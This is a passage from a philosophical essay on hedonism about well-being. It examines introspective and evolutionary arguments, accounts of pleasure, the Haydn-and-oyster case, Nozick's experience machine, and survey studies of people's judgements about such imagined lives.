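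But the comparison shows at most that human achievements are worth less than we suppose, not that they are worth nothing. A being with far more intense pleasures than ours would also make human enjoyment look small, but we would not conclude that enjoying a meal doesn't benefit us.

### Whether introspection shows that pleasure is good

If careful people disagree after reflection, perhaps reflection isn't reliable. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, accepts that hedonism is counterintuitive and argues that we should trust introspection over intuition. His argument, slightly shortened, is as follows:

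1. When people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them is wrong.
2. People disagree widely about morality, so there is a lot of moral error.
3. Where there is a lot of error about a subject, we should keep only beliefs that come from a reliable process.
4. The only reliable source of moral belief is introspection, which shows that pleasure is good and displeasure bad.
5. So we should keep that belief and whatever follows from it, and doubt the rest.

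For the second step, Sinhababu cites the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and had slept with his mother's suitors. Homer presents the hangings as a minor event in a happy ending. People can reliably tell by introspection how loud a sound they hear is, and Sinhababu thinks they can also tell by introspection that a pleasure is good.

This argument concerns what is good in general, and it less clearly undermines beliefs about well-being. Very few people have doubted that it is good to have friends, though they have disagreed sharply about whom they may kill. Sinhababu answers that agreement can also come from an unreliable source. For example, if every culture teaches that children should support their elderly parents, this may be because parents do most of the teaching.

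The bigger difficulty is the claim about introspection. Someone can be an excellent judge of how loud music is and a poor judge of whether it is beautiful, so reliability about the character of an experience needn't extend to its value. Kahane applies this distinction to pain. A person may know by introspection that she is in pain, and even what the pain is like, but it is a further claim that she directly observes its badness. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Carlsmith (2022) considers a sceptic who grants that pleasure seems good but asks whether it is as it seems. The hedonist wants to answer that we can't be wrong about this, just as we can't be wrong about the redness of an experience of red. Carlsmith considers the whole line of argument so muddled that it may contain no intelligible position to reject.

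There is also some disagreement about pleasure. Sidgwick mentioned a Stoic-minded moralist who feels the pull of pleasure as much as anyone, but holds that philosophy shows it is an illusion to judge pleasure desirable. If disagreement discredits intuitions about friendship or achievement, a hedonist needs to explain why it doesn't discredit this judgement too.

### The argument from evolution

Sinhababu adds in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* that the evolutionary history of our moral beliefs makes most of them unlikely to be reliable. Singer and de Lazari-Radek have made the best-known use of this idea on behalf of utilitarianism. Their own target is not friendship or knowledge but the belief that people have special reason to favour themselves and their families:

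1. If natural selection would have led people to a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that it seems obvious is little evidence for it.
2. Natural selection would have led people to favour themselves and their kin, because those who did so left more descendants.
3. It would not have led them to universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good matters equally, because people who help strangers at their own expense usually leave fewer descendants.
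4. So universal benevolence is more likely to be something we know by reason.

They call the argument persuasive but not decisive. Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, replies that egoism is no more vulnerable to it than benevolence is. In any case, the argument is about whose good matters, not what that good consists in.

To support hedonism, the argument has to undermine belief in the other goods. Crisp's earlier paper sketches how it might do this for achievement. Hunter-gatherer groups probably rewarded their successful members with food and esteem, so people would have come to prize success whether or not it was good for them in itself. Singer and de Lazari-Radek likewise say they are sceptical of most moral intuitions, whether evolution or culture explains them.

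Kahane objects that the argument undermines belief in the value of pleasure at least as much. He quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who asks us to imagine a creature that relished and sought out the feeling of its bones breaking. It would have left few descendants. Natural selection would therefore have led people to think pain is bad whether or not it is, and Kahane thinks this is about the easiest value judgement to explain in this way. The views of well-being most likely to survive the argument are strange ones, such as the view that the best life consists of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. Katz (2008) also recognises that someone could use evolutionary arguments against beliefs about the value of pleasure and pain.

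Crisp thinks pleasure has a better claim to be a real value than individual achievement does, because all human beings have sought pleasure, while cultures differ in how much they prize achievement. But if natural selection explains why people seek pleasure, we should expect all of them to seek it. Nor can a hedonist reply that evolution discredits all theories of well-being equally and so leaves hedonism no worse off than its rivals. Kahane gives the analogy of cult members who disagree about why their leader is great, then discover that they all believe in his greatness because they were brainwashed. They should stop believing he is great rather than go back to arguing about why.

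A hedonist could reply that natural selection explains why people feel pain, but that once they feel it they can tell that it is bad. Knowledge of arithmetic also depends on an evolved capacity, yet nobody doubts that seven and five make twelve. But the cases differ, as Singer and de Lazari-Radek themselves point out, because a capacity for mathematics that led to false results would not have helped our ancestors survive. The reply also assumes that people can observe the badness of pain directly, which is the disputed claim about introspection. If they can, the evolutionary argument may help a hedonist by undermining rival views, but otherwise it undermines hedonism too.

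Another response is to deny that any facts about value are independent of what people care about. Evolution then gives no reason to doubt that pain is bad for people, since it is bad because of how they feel about it. But evolution then gives no reason to doubt the value of friendship and achievement either, since people care about those too.

### What pleasure is

All these arguments assume that we know what pleasure is. Moore thought that it is a single sensation, a little like a taste, which many different activities cause. But the pleasures of a good meal, a brisk walk and a string quartet don't seem to have any sensation in common. Sidgwick looked for a quality shared by the coarsest and the most refined pleasures, and could not find one.

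Pleasantness may be more like loudness than like a taste. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that completely different sounds all have a volume, by which we can rank them. Pleasantness might likewise be a felt quality that very different experiences share. Crisp objects that we can hear and compare how loud a bell and a car horn are, but that we find no such common quality when we attend to our pleasures.

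Neuroscience may help the felt-tone theory here. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach describe pleasure as a "hedonic gloss" that brain systems add to sensations. Singer and de Lazari-Radek first took this to mean that pleasure isn't a sensation, but they now concede that the gloss may be one kind of feeling, in which case pleasures do have something in common. They also see a new problem. If pleasure is just one feeling among others, why should it be the only one that benefits people? Heathwood imagines a creature that is not at all attracted to the supposed feeling of pleasure or bothered by the feeling of pain. It would be odd to tell this creature that its life is going wonderfully because it has so much of the first feeling.

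Attitude theories avoid the problem. On one reading of Sidgwick, an experience is pleasant if the person likes it for its other qualities. The meal, the walk and the quartet need nothing in common except that she likes them. Sensations such as itching and nausea are not exactly painful, but they count as unpleasant because people dislike them.

In Crisp's version of the theory, a person who enjoys an experience wants it while she is having it. She need not want it to continue, since a whiff of perfume can be delightful to someone who would feel sick if it lasted. But she must want it because of how it feels. An artist who finds creative work acutely stressful, but wants the experience because she thinks it valuable, isn't enjoying herself.

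Fred Feldman takes the basic attitude to be one of being pleased *about* something, which need not be an experience. Ines can be pleased that her plants have survived the virus while her back aches and her feet are cold. Being pleased about something is more than getting pleasure from it. As Pallies notes, if solar flares caused him pleasant feelings, it wouldn't follow that he took pleasure in them. Heathwood explains this attitude in terms of genuine attraction.

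This brings hedonism very close to desire theory. If an experience is good for Ines because she wants it, why can't a friendship be good for her for the same reason? Crisp answers that something is good for a person only if it is an experience and the person likes it. He thinks the restriction to experiences is reasonable because many people feel strongly that well-being is a matter of conscious experience. But that belief is the experience requirement, so on this account of pleasure the case for hedonism depends heavily on that requirement.

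In *Reviving Hedonism*, Fanciullo (2020) explains the remaining difference as one about where the value lies. For a hedonist, what benefits Ines is the experience of being pleased about her plants. A theory that places the benefit in the thing she is pleased about is no longer hedonism.

The choice between accounts of pleasure also affects the earlier arguments. The argument that we can observe goodness in pleasure, as we hear volume in a sound, is stronger if pleasure is a felt quality. But a person might be indifferent to that quality, so hedonism loses the advantage of never counting something as good for a person who doesn't care about it. Attitude theories keep this advantage, but they make it harder to see why only experiences should count.

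### Bentham's measure

A hedonist also has to say how much each pleasure is worth. Besides intensity and duration, Bentham listed how likely a pleasure is, how soon it will come, whether it will lead to more pleasure or to pain, and how many people it will reach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these other features concern only a person's future pleasures and pains or other people. The simplest way to combine intensity and duration is to multiply them, count unpleasant experiences as negative, and add up the results.

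Suppose that on an ordinary day at the seed company, Ines works for eight hours with pleasure at an intensity of 1 and spends five hours with friends at an intensity of 4. On a day on the project, she works for ten hours at an intensity of 2, spends two hours with friends at 4, and lies awake for two hours at −4. The rest of each day is neutral.

- Seed company: (8 × 1) + (5 × 4) = 28
- Project: (10 × 2) + (2 × 4) + (2 × −4) = 20

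She loses 8 units a day, or 23,360 over eight years. If her delight at the resistant plant had an intensity of 10 for all sixteen waking hours of a day, that day would be worth 160 units, 132 more than a day at the seed company. She would need about 177 such days to make up for her loss.

This calculation requires a measure of *how much* more pleasant one experience is than another, not just a ranking. If Ines's enjoyment of the project rose from 2 to 3, she would still enjoy it more than her old work and less than an evening with friends, but a day on the project would then be worth 30 units, and she would be better off there. The measure also needs a zero point. Crisp suggests asking whether a person prefers an experience to having no experience at all, and how strongly. One unit could then be a minute of experience that she prefers to nothing with a certain strength. This suits attitude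 theories, though he notes that the strength of a desire has more than one aspect, including how readily a person pursues the thing and how satisfied she feels when she gets it. On a felt-tone theory, intensity would be the strength of the tone itself.

The calculation also puts pleasure and pain on one scale, so that two hours with friends exactly cancel two hours of lying awake. Sidgwick thought pain is the negative of pleasure. Singer and de Lazari-Radek used to agree, but the philosopher Adam Shriver has made them less sure. He argues that pleasure and pain involve different parts of the brain and relate differently to motivation. If pleasure and pain are separate quantities, a hedonist has to weigh one against the other by judgement, much as an objective list theorist weighs friendship against knowledge. Adding up several people's happiness also requires that an intensity of 4 means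 the same for Ines as for a farmer.

If a pleasure's value is its intensity multiplied by its duration, then any pleasure, however weak, can be worth more than a strong one if it lasts long enough. Four hours at an intensity of 1 are worth as much as one hour at 4. A creature that felt only the mildest contentment, but lived long enough, would therefore have a better life than any human being. Mill hoped to avoid this conclusion by distinguishing higher from lower pleasures.

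## Imagined lives as tests of hedonism

The creature with its endless mild contentment is one of several imagined lives that philosophers use to test theories of well-being. Such tests are clearest when only one thing varies. Suppose Ines never learns of her colleague's swap, while in another version of her life she did breed the resistant plant and is just as delighted about it for the rest of her life. The two lives feel exactly the same, so a hedonist has to say she is equally well off in both. If she is even slightly better off in the life where she succeeded, hedonism about well-being is false.

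In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker proposes a general test for whether something is part of well-being. We imagine two possible lives for someone that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of the candidate good. If that life is no better for her, the candidate is not part of well-being. If it is better, we still have to ask why, because the extra good may have brought something else with it. Pleasure passes this test. Hooker imagines that Ajay discovers a drink he can savour each night before bed, or starts having delightful dreams. He achieves and learns nothing more, yet he seems a little better off. Hedonists claim that nothing else would pass.

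### Haydn and the oyster

In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp imagines a soul in heaven waiting for a life on earth. An angel offers it a choice of two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, be cheerful and popular, and die at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild sensual pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

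Suppose that Haydn's life contains 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains 0.1.

- Haydn: 77 × 100 = 7,700
- An oyster that lives for 77,000 years: 77,000 × 0.1 = 7,700

A hedonist who multiplies pleasure's intensity by its duration should be indifferent between these lives, and should prefer the oyster's if it lasts one year longer. Different numbers would change only how long the oyster must live for this to hold. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, traces the case to the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who described a similar creature in 1927 and accepted the conclusion. Kraut rejects it, assumes his audience will too, and looks for the mistaken step in the argument.

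The oyster has no conception of itself as something that lasts, so perhaps the good it has each day doesn't add up to more good over time. But a dog may also lack this conception, and a long happy life still seems better for a dog than a short one.

A hedonist could also say that each year of the oyster's pleasure adds less value than the year before, while still holding that only pleasure benefits anyone. If each year were worth 0.1% less than the last, the total could never exceed 100 units (0.1 ÷ 0.001), which Haydn gets in a single year. But the oyster's pleasure in its ten-thousandth year would be worth almost nothing despite feeling the same as ever, which is awkward for a theory on which the value of an experience depends on how it feels. If the badness of pain shrank in the same way, it would hardly matter whether the oyster spent that year in agony.

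Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures offers another reply. He said that to find out which of two pleasures is better, we should ask people who have experienced both. If nearly all of them prefer one, and would not give it up for any amount of the other they are capable of enjoying, it is the higher pleasure. Haydn would presumably not have traded his music for a lifetime of warm baths. Strictly, though, that preference is evidence only about a human lifetime of baths, because no human could enjoy 77,000 years of them.

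Critics usually present Mill with a dilemma. If the higher pleasure is better because it is more pleasant, then its quality is just a greater quantity of pleasure, and a long enough oyster life will again contain more. If it is better because it is nobler, then something other than pleasure makes lives better, and Mill has abandoned hedonism.

Crisp thinks hedonists can avoid this problem. He imagines a woman who has just finished *Pride and Prejudice* and who also enjoys ice-cold lemonade on a hot day. She may say that however long the lemonade lasted, she would never enjoy it as much as the novel, because she was enjoying the novel's wit and characters. The enjoyment is still all that benefits her, so Crisp doesn't have to give up hedonism.

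Suppose the angel then alters the soul's desires so that, even with full knowledge of both lives, the soul wants the oyster's pleasures much more strongly than Haydn's. Crisp accepts that the oyster life would then be better for the soul. He suggests that we resist this conclusion because we are judging by our own preferences, or because we regard creativity as valuable in itself. But hedonism's critics think creativity is valuable in itself, so Crisp needs an independent reason to think it isn't.

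Other hedonists let the worth of what a person enjoys affect how much the enjoyment benefits her. Gregory compares pleasure to a phone that is the only source of noise in an office, though how much noise it makes depends on how many students have the number. Similarly, pleasure could be the only source of well-being even if other things determined how much well-being it produced. Gregory finds the view coherent but thinks it has unwelcome consequences. Someone who loves his Ferrari might be doing worse than he thinks because Ferraris don't matter much. Two people with identical experiences could also differ in well-being, so a hedonist who accepts this view gives up the experience requirement, which for many people was the main attraction of hedonism.

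Kraut keeps that requirement and gives up hedonism. He thinks well-being consists of many kinds of good experience, and that pleasure is only one ingredient. If you were looking forward to hearing an orchestra and someone gave you the pleasure without the sound, you would be disappointed. He argues that enough of these richer experiences outweighs any amount of the oyster's kind, just as a student who writes a few A papers is better than one who writes many C papers. He offers no further explanation because he thinks people who know both kinds of experience can tell which is better. Mill made the same appeal to competent judges, but claimed that they were judging pleasure alone.

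Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, stays closer to hedonism and emphasises the diversity of a person's pleasures. This would help hedonists answer the oyster case, since the oyster has the same pleasure over and over, but not a case in which the pleasures are equally varied and only their objects differ in worth.

### Pleasure in cruelty

Suppose two men enjoy their evenings equally. One watches football, and the other rereads copies of the letters he has been sending to terrorise a neighbour. Many people feel that the second man's life is worse for him, apart from the harm he does to the neighbour.

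Gregory replies on the hedonist's behalf that this may confuse a bad life with a life that is bad for the person who lives it. Some awful people seem to have had lives that were extremely good for them, and what is best for a person sometimes involves wronging others. If we wanted to punish the letter-writer by making him worse off, an obvious method would be to spoil his evenings, and it is hard to see why that would work if his pleasure did him no good.

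Hooker, who is not a hedonist, reaches a similar conclusion by asking when we feel sorry for people. We feel sorry for those who lack pleasure, friends, knowledge or achievement, but not usually for those who fail to live morally good lives. He therefore tentatively concludes that moral goodness is not in itself part of well-being. He doubts that we withhold sympathy only because we think such people deserve to do badly, since people often feel sorry for someone they love while also blaming him.

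So cruelty is not a strong counterexample to hedonism about well-being. It is a bigger problem for hedonism about value, which implies that each of the letter-writer's pleasant evenings makes the world better in one respect.

### The experience machine

Nozick's machine tests whether it matters if a person's experiences correspond to anything real. In the version he published in 1974, neuroscientists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank. Every two years you come out briefly to choose the experiences for the next two. Nozick thought you should refuse to plug in, for three reasons. People want to *do* things, not just to have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has long been in the tank is "an indeterminate blob". And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything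 people have made.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers the 1989 version, in which you enter for the rest of your life and forget that you did. Friendly beings from another galaxy supply machines for everyone, so nobody needs you to stay outside. These changes remove some irrelevant reasons for refusing. For example, someone might turn down the earlier machine because coming out every two years would be depressing, and a hedonist could agree with her.

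Readers are also supposed to assume that the machine works perfectly and that the person in the tank is still them. Some philosophers doubt the second assumption. Christopher Belshaw points out that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to be rivalling Proust would find this odd unless the machine had changed much of her memory. The encyclopedia regards this objection as a refusal to accept the terms of the thought experiment.

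Nozick asks whether plugging in "would constitute the very best life, or tie for being best" (quoted in Stevenson 2018, *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*), not just whether the tank is better than a life of torture, which it obviously could be. If only experience matters, the answer to his question should be yes. The case therefore threatens Kraut's theory as much as hedonism.

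The fact that most people would refuse doesn't prove that contact with reality is good for them or that hedonism is false. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that everyone should. People can also care about things that don't benefit them, as Ines perhaps did when she left the seed company.

The better argument treats the refusals as something to be explained. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set it out in detail, and a shortened version runs as follows:

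1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. Even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality.
3. The best explanation of this is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of *that* is that reality is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, only how experiences feel is good or bad for people in itself.
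6. So it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

Anyone who offers a better explanation at step 3 or step 4 can resist the conclusion. Surveys have tested step 2 and whether people prefer whichever life they think they already have.

At step 3, Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure drives even the refusals, because the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this argument depends on psychological hedonism, and that the refusals look like evidence against it. A weaker claim is more plausible, that people refuse because the thought of climbing into the tank is distressing. People often avoid immediate distress even when facing it would make them better off later, as when they put off going to the dentist.

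Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, adds that even if Silverstein is right about where our desires come from, it would not follow that pleasure is the only good. Similarly, if we have our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, it doesn't follow that we should trust the judgement that reproduction is good over our other value judgements. This is a good reply to someone who thinks Silverstein's story supports hedonism. But a hedonist who only wants to block Nozick's argument doesn't need the story to show that pleasure is the only good. If people want contact with reality because it has usually led to pleasure, their wanting it is weaker evidence that it benefits them in some other way.

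Step 4 has a different weakness. A person may refuse because she thinks a life in the tank would be self-indulgent or pointless, not because she thinks it would be bad for her. Nozick told his readers to set aside their duties to others, but it is hard to set aside every thought about what is worth doing with a life. Stevenson suggests that people's answers are calculations about pay-offs and trade-offs rather than direct intuitions about value, which would help explain why they answer different versions of the case differently.

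Kraut argues that reality matters less than Nozick thought. If the machine gives a music lover the experience of hearing Bach's sonatas for solo violin, note for note, he is no worse off for being wrong about where the sound comes from. Someone who spends her life reading novels is absorbed in people who don't exist and changes nothing in the world, but it would be philistine to call her life a poor one. Kraut also imagines a three-year-old who asks the machine for the taste of chocolate cake and renews the order every two years. She has chosen badly, but eating real cake all day would be just as bad a choice, even if it never made her sick, so the problem is that her experience is narrow, not that it is an illusion.

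These examples are convincing partly because Kraut has chosen experiences that don't need to correspond to anything. Friendship does, and he says he has left aside the problem of false friends. The examples also suggest that "contact with reality" is too crude a description of what the machine removes. As Kraut notes, a good enough machine could convey everything in a physics book, and the person in the tank would then know a great deal about the real world. It could also teach Ines virology, but it couldn't give her a resistant plant or a colleague who liked her.

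### Lives that feel the same

Nozick asks whether people would give up pleasure for the sake of reality. In other cases, two lives contain equal pleasure, and the only question is which is better. Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies believing that his family loves him and that his colleagues and community respect him. In fact, they have all been deceiving him for their own gain. Another man has exactly the same experiences, but his beliefs are true. Most people think the second man had the better life, but hedonism implies that the two lives were equally good.

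A hedonist might say that the deceived man's happiness was fragile, since he could have found out at any moment. Gregory answers by imagining him as an astronaut on a one-way mission, who is already out of contact with the human race and thinks happily about the family that doesn't respect him. Nobody can tell him the truth now, but his life may still seem to lack something.

Crisp's version compares P, who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and loves other people, with Q, who has been in an experience machine since birth. The machine replays P's experiences to Q exactly. Lin uses a similar pair of lives, A in reality and B in the machine, for a very short argument:

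1. A is better off than B.
2. If hedonism is true, A is not better off than B.
3. So hedonism is false.

No premise is about what anyone would choose or desire, so Silverstein's account of where desires come from is less obviously relevant. Lin himself thinks the experience machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't decisively rule it out.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that moral judgement interferes with the comparison. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think the real life seems better because it contributes something to the world, which is not the same as being better for the person living it. We could test this by supposing that P's manuscript burns before anyone reads it, and that other scientists would have made her discoveries in the same week. If P still seems better off than Q, her contribution to the world can't be the whole reason. Gregory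 is unconvinced by the moral explanation, because the machine life still seems worse to him when he is careful to consider only well-being.

Crisp questions whether P is autonomous. If earlier causes determine everything P does, it isn't clear that she runs her own life any more than Q does. This may weaken one reason for preferring P's life, but not the others, such as the fact that P has friends and Q doesn't.

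Bramble responds by asking why success, if it can benefit people without affecting their experience, should stop benefiting them when they die. Van Gogh was lonely, ill and almost unappreciated, and became enormously famous after his death. If that fame was good for him, then his life wasn't so unfortunate after all, but Bramble thinks it was clearly unfortunate. He concedes in a note that posthumous success might be a very small benefit, though he can't think of a principled reason why it would always be small. Even a very small benefit would refute hedonism, so his argument works only if we judge that Van Gogh gained nothing at all from his fame.

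### The freebie problem

Weijers and Nicholls have a more general objection to paired lives. P's life contains everything in Q's life that a hedonist values, and contact with reality as well. That contact is a "freebie", because it requires giving up no pleasure. So anyone who isn't absolutely certain that only experience matters should choose P's life to be on the safe side.

Suppose someone is 99% sure of hedonism and gives the remaining 1% to a theory on which contact with reality adds 500 units to a life. For her, the expected value of P's life is higher by 0.01 × 500 = 5 units. She should therefore choose it, even though she thinks the two lives are almost certainly equally good. If nearly everyone chooses P, this may show only that nearly everyone has some doubt about hedonism.

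This is a serious problem when the question is which life to choose, but less clearly a problem for Lin, whose premise is that A *is* better off. A person may accept a free lottery ticket while believing it won't win, and a near-certain hedonist could likewise choose P's life while believing it is no better. Weijers and Nicholls think choosing a life and judging it better are usually the same. That depends on how carefully people separate the two questions, and on whether they are given the option of saying the lives are equal.

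Weijers and Nicholls would go back to weighing pleasure against contact with reality. They would ask people to rate two people's lives from 1 to 10, a very happy life spent in the machine and a slightly happy one spent in reality. Slight doubts about hedonism would not be enough to make someone rate the real life higher. But even if people rate the machine life higher, reality might still be good for its own sake, just not good enough to make up for so much lost pleasure.

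A smaller difference in pleasure would be a useful compromise. If Q's life contained 50 more units than P's, the near-certain hedonist would choose Q's, since she expects to gain only 5 units from reality. With the same 500 units at stake, anyone who still chose P's would have to be more than 10% confident that reality benefits people in itself.

### The same test for other theories

Imagined lives can also test hedonism's rivals. Rawls's mathematician, who wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, is a problem for desire theories. Suppose there are two such men, neither of whom gets any pleasure from counting. One gets the right total, while the other misses a single blade and never finds out. The standard desire theory implies that the first man is better off, perhaps by a lot, because he got what he wanted most.

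Hooker thinks that satisfying such a strange desire would not in itself benefit anyone, and says the same of wanting a saucer of mud or wanting to turn on as many radios as possible. If the man *enjoyed* thinking that he had counted correctly, the enjoyment would benefit him, but a hedonist can accept that too.

A desire theorist can reply that we don't really imagine the case. We find it hard to believe that someone could care about grass as much as Ines cares about cassava, so we may picture a compulsion instead. This may be true, but the freebie problem makes the case harder to dismiss. Anyone who gives desire theory even a small chance of being right has some reason to prefer the accurate count. If people still think neither man is better off, they must find the theory very implausible in this case.

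Objective list theories have trouble with people who have the listed goods but are unmoved by them. Crisp's R, for example, writes her great novel and makes her discoveries without any enjoyment. Hooker accepts that such goods can benefit a person who doesn't appreciate them, and even one who resents them. He imagines a woman who resents a relationship for years, then comes to see it as one of the most significant things in her life. She may think that she was better off all along than she realised. If so, Hooker argues, this was true before she thought it and would have been true even if she never had.

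The happy ending makes this easier to accept than it should be. Without it, the woman resents the relationship until she dies. Hooker has to say that the relationship was still good for her in one way, though the distress it caused may have outweighed the benefit. Many people who are sure that the deceived businessman was missing something will find this harder to believe.

Joseph Raz avoided both problems by combining the two kinds of requirement. He held that well-being consists in the wholehearted and successful pursuit of worthwhile goals. Counting grass doesn't benefit the mathematician, because it isn't worthwhile, and the relationship doesn't benefit the woman while she resents it. But Raz also held that someone with no particular interest in beaches is no better off for lying on one and enjoying the sun. Hooker sides with the hedonists on this point. Ajay's drink before bed has nothing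 to do with his goals, but it still makes him a little better off.

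## Surveys of judgements about imagined lives

Nozick expected his readers to refuse his machine but never counted how many would. Many philosophers assumed that everyone else would refuse too. The New Zealand philosopher Dan Weijers listed 28 scholars who had written that the case refutes hedonism or similar theories. Since about 2010, he and others have presented versions of the case to students and members of the public, changing the details to find out what people are reacting to.

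### How many people refuse the machine

Most people refuse the experience machine, but the size of the majority varies. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter description in *Nozick's experience machine*, and 71% refused. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of conference slides, Weijers (2018) asked 140 American adults what would be best for themselves, telling them that they had already tried a machine and that life in it was free of illness. Only 58% refused.

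Weijers also asked his students to explain their answers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused had ignored something the story told them to assume, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing, and some mentioned their responsibilities to others. None of these is a reason to think that reality itself is good for a person. But if we discard the 34%, about 44 of the remaining 57 students still refuse, so failing to follow the instructions explains only some of the refusals. Weijers classed another 10% as overreacting because they found the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia criticizes this as unfair, since the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out.

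Hindriks and Douven then replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences. Acceptance rose from 29% to 53%, and 89% would take a different pill that made them function better. The tank and electrodes may have put people off the machine, but the experience pill also takes away much less. If Ines took it, she might enjoy her failed experiments, but she would still be trying to breed cassava and would still have real colleagues. The encyclopedia therefore treats the pill as a separate thought experiment, about whether it matters that people's feelings suit their situation. The rise to 53% doesn't show how many people would accept the machine if it were less frightening.

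### Status quo bias

Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer the current state of affairs because it is current. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes evidence of it in everyday choices. In one experiment, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random for filling in a survey, and could freely swap it for the other. If only their tastes had mattered, about half should have swapped, but only about 10% did. In another, researchers offered electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Some customers already had an expensive, reliable service and others a cheap, unreliable one. About 60% of each group preferred the combination labelled as their current one, and only 6% preferred the other group's.

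Nozick asks people whether they would give up the only life they know, so this bias could make them refuse even if they cared about nothing but pleasure. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to check for it. The experimenter asks people to imagine that they already have the option they rejected. If they refused the machine because they value reality, they should also want to leave a machine they are already in.

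Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, tried this in 2010 with undergraduates who had not studied philosophy. They were to imagine that a stranger comes to the door, explains that their whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether they want to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes three versions, and Weijers discusses a fourth:

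- When De Brigard said nothing about their real life, 54% chose reality.
- When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 13% chose reality.
- When they were really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco, 50% chose reality.
- When he told them only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, 41% chose reality.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13% of people would leave a machine they were already in, but doesn't mention that their real life would be in prison. The figure comes only from that version of the case, in which three of 24 students chose to leave. It is little evidence of status quo bias, because someone who values reality highly could still prefer a pleasant illusion to a real prison. A fairer comparison is between the 84% who chose reality in Weijers's test of Nozick's case and the 54% who chose it when De Brigard gave no details about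 their real life.

A drop of 30 percentage points is still large, but the two groups were at different universities and read different stories, and De Brigard didn't test Nozick's own version. He also had only 24 students per version, so the difference between 54% and 50% is a single student, and either figure could easily have been between a third and two thirds in a larger group.

Monaco is the most interesting of the four cases because reality there offers wealth as well as truth. Someone who cared only about pleasure should probably leave the machine, and so should someone who cared about both pleasure and reality. Half the students stayed, which suggests they were attached to the life they had. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as a possible explanation. This discredits the students' choice less than bias would, since it can be sensible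 to turn down a life one knows almost nothing about.

The reversed case is also a problem for hedonists. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that any status quo bias now favours staying in the machine. Yet about half the students who knew nothing about their real lives were willing to give up everyone and everything familiar to find out.

### Friends, homes and Smith's objections

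Basil Smith, a philosopher who criticised De Brigard's experiments in 2011, thought that the students who chose to stay in the machine need not have been biased. They would have lost particular people and places by leaving, and Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, explains that Smith considered it rational to hold on to these. Smith ran his own survey with a more varied group in two countries. When he emphasised that they would have to start a new life in reality, 71% preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's fourth version.

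Weijers replies that some status quo bias would remain even after allowing for these losses. He also tried to measure how much relationships matter. He gave 101 American adults the same story as the 140 who had mostly refused the machine, but added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and could no longer be contacted. Of this group, 68% accepted the machine, compared with 42% of the 140. In both versions, people who entered would seem to meet improved copies of their loved ones.

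Weijers concludes that people care less about reality than about their relationships. But the change also fits hedonism, because the extra sentence makes life outside the machine much lonelier. A person who cared only about how her life felt would have more reason to plug in once her friends had gone. To separate the two explanations, Weijers would have to make life outside equally pleasant in both versions, perhaps by promising new friends who were just as good company.

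It also matters which attachments Smith has in mind. If someone refuses Nozick's machine because she wants to be with her actual sister rather than a perfect copy, she cares about something besides experience. In De Brigard's version, the sister is already a simulation, so people who stay for her sake may want the relationship to go on *feeling* as it always has, which is less of a problem for hedonism.

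Smith also objected more broadly that De Brigard's samples were small and consisted entirely of students, and that he reported too little about his procedure. The encyclopedia answers that the experiments were meant to challenge what philosophers had assumed about everyone's reactions, which doesn't require a representative sample of humanity. That is a fair point, but 24 students are too few to show reliably even what students think.

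Smith also argued that no survey could test the experience machine, because a person filling in a form is not in the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. This is a serious problem for a survey meant to predict how many people would enter the machine. But if the aim is to collect considered judgements about which life is better, some distance from the decision may help, as the encyclopedia suggests.

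### Choosing a life for Boris

To reduce the bias in both directions, Weijers invented a stranger called Boris, who discovers that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and won't remember choosing. Weijers asked students to ignore the effects on anyone else and say which would be best for Boris, and 55% said the machine, whereas only 16% had accepted Nozick's offer for themselves.

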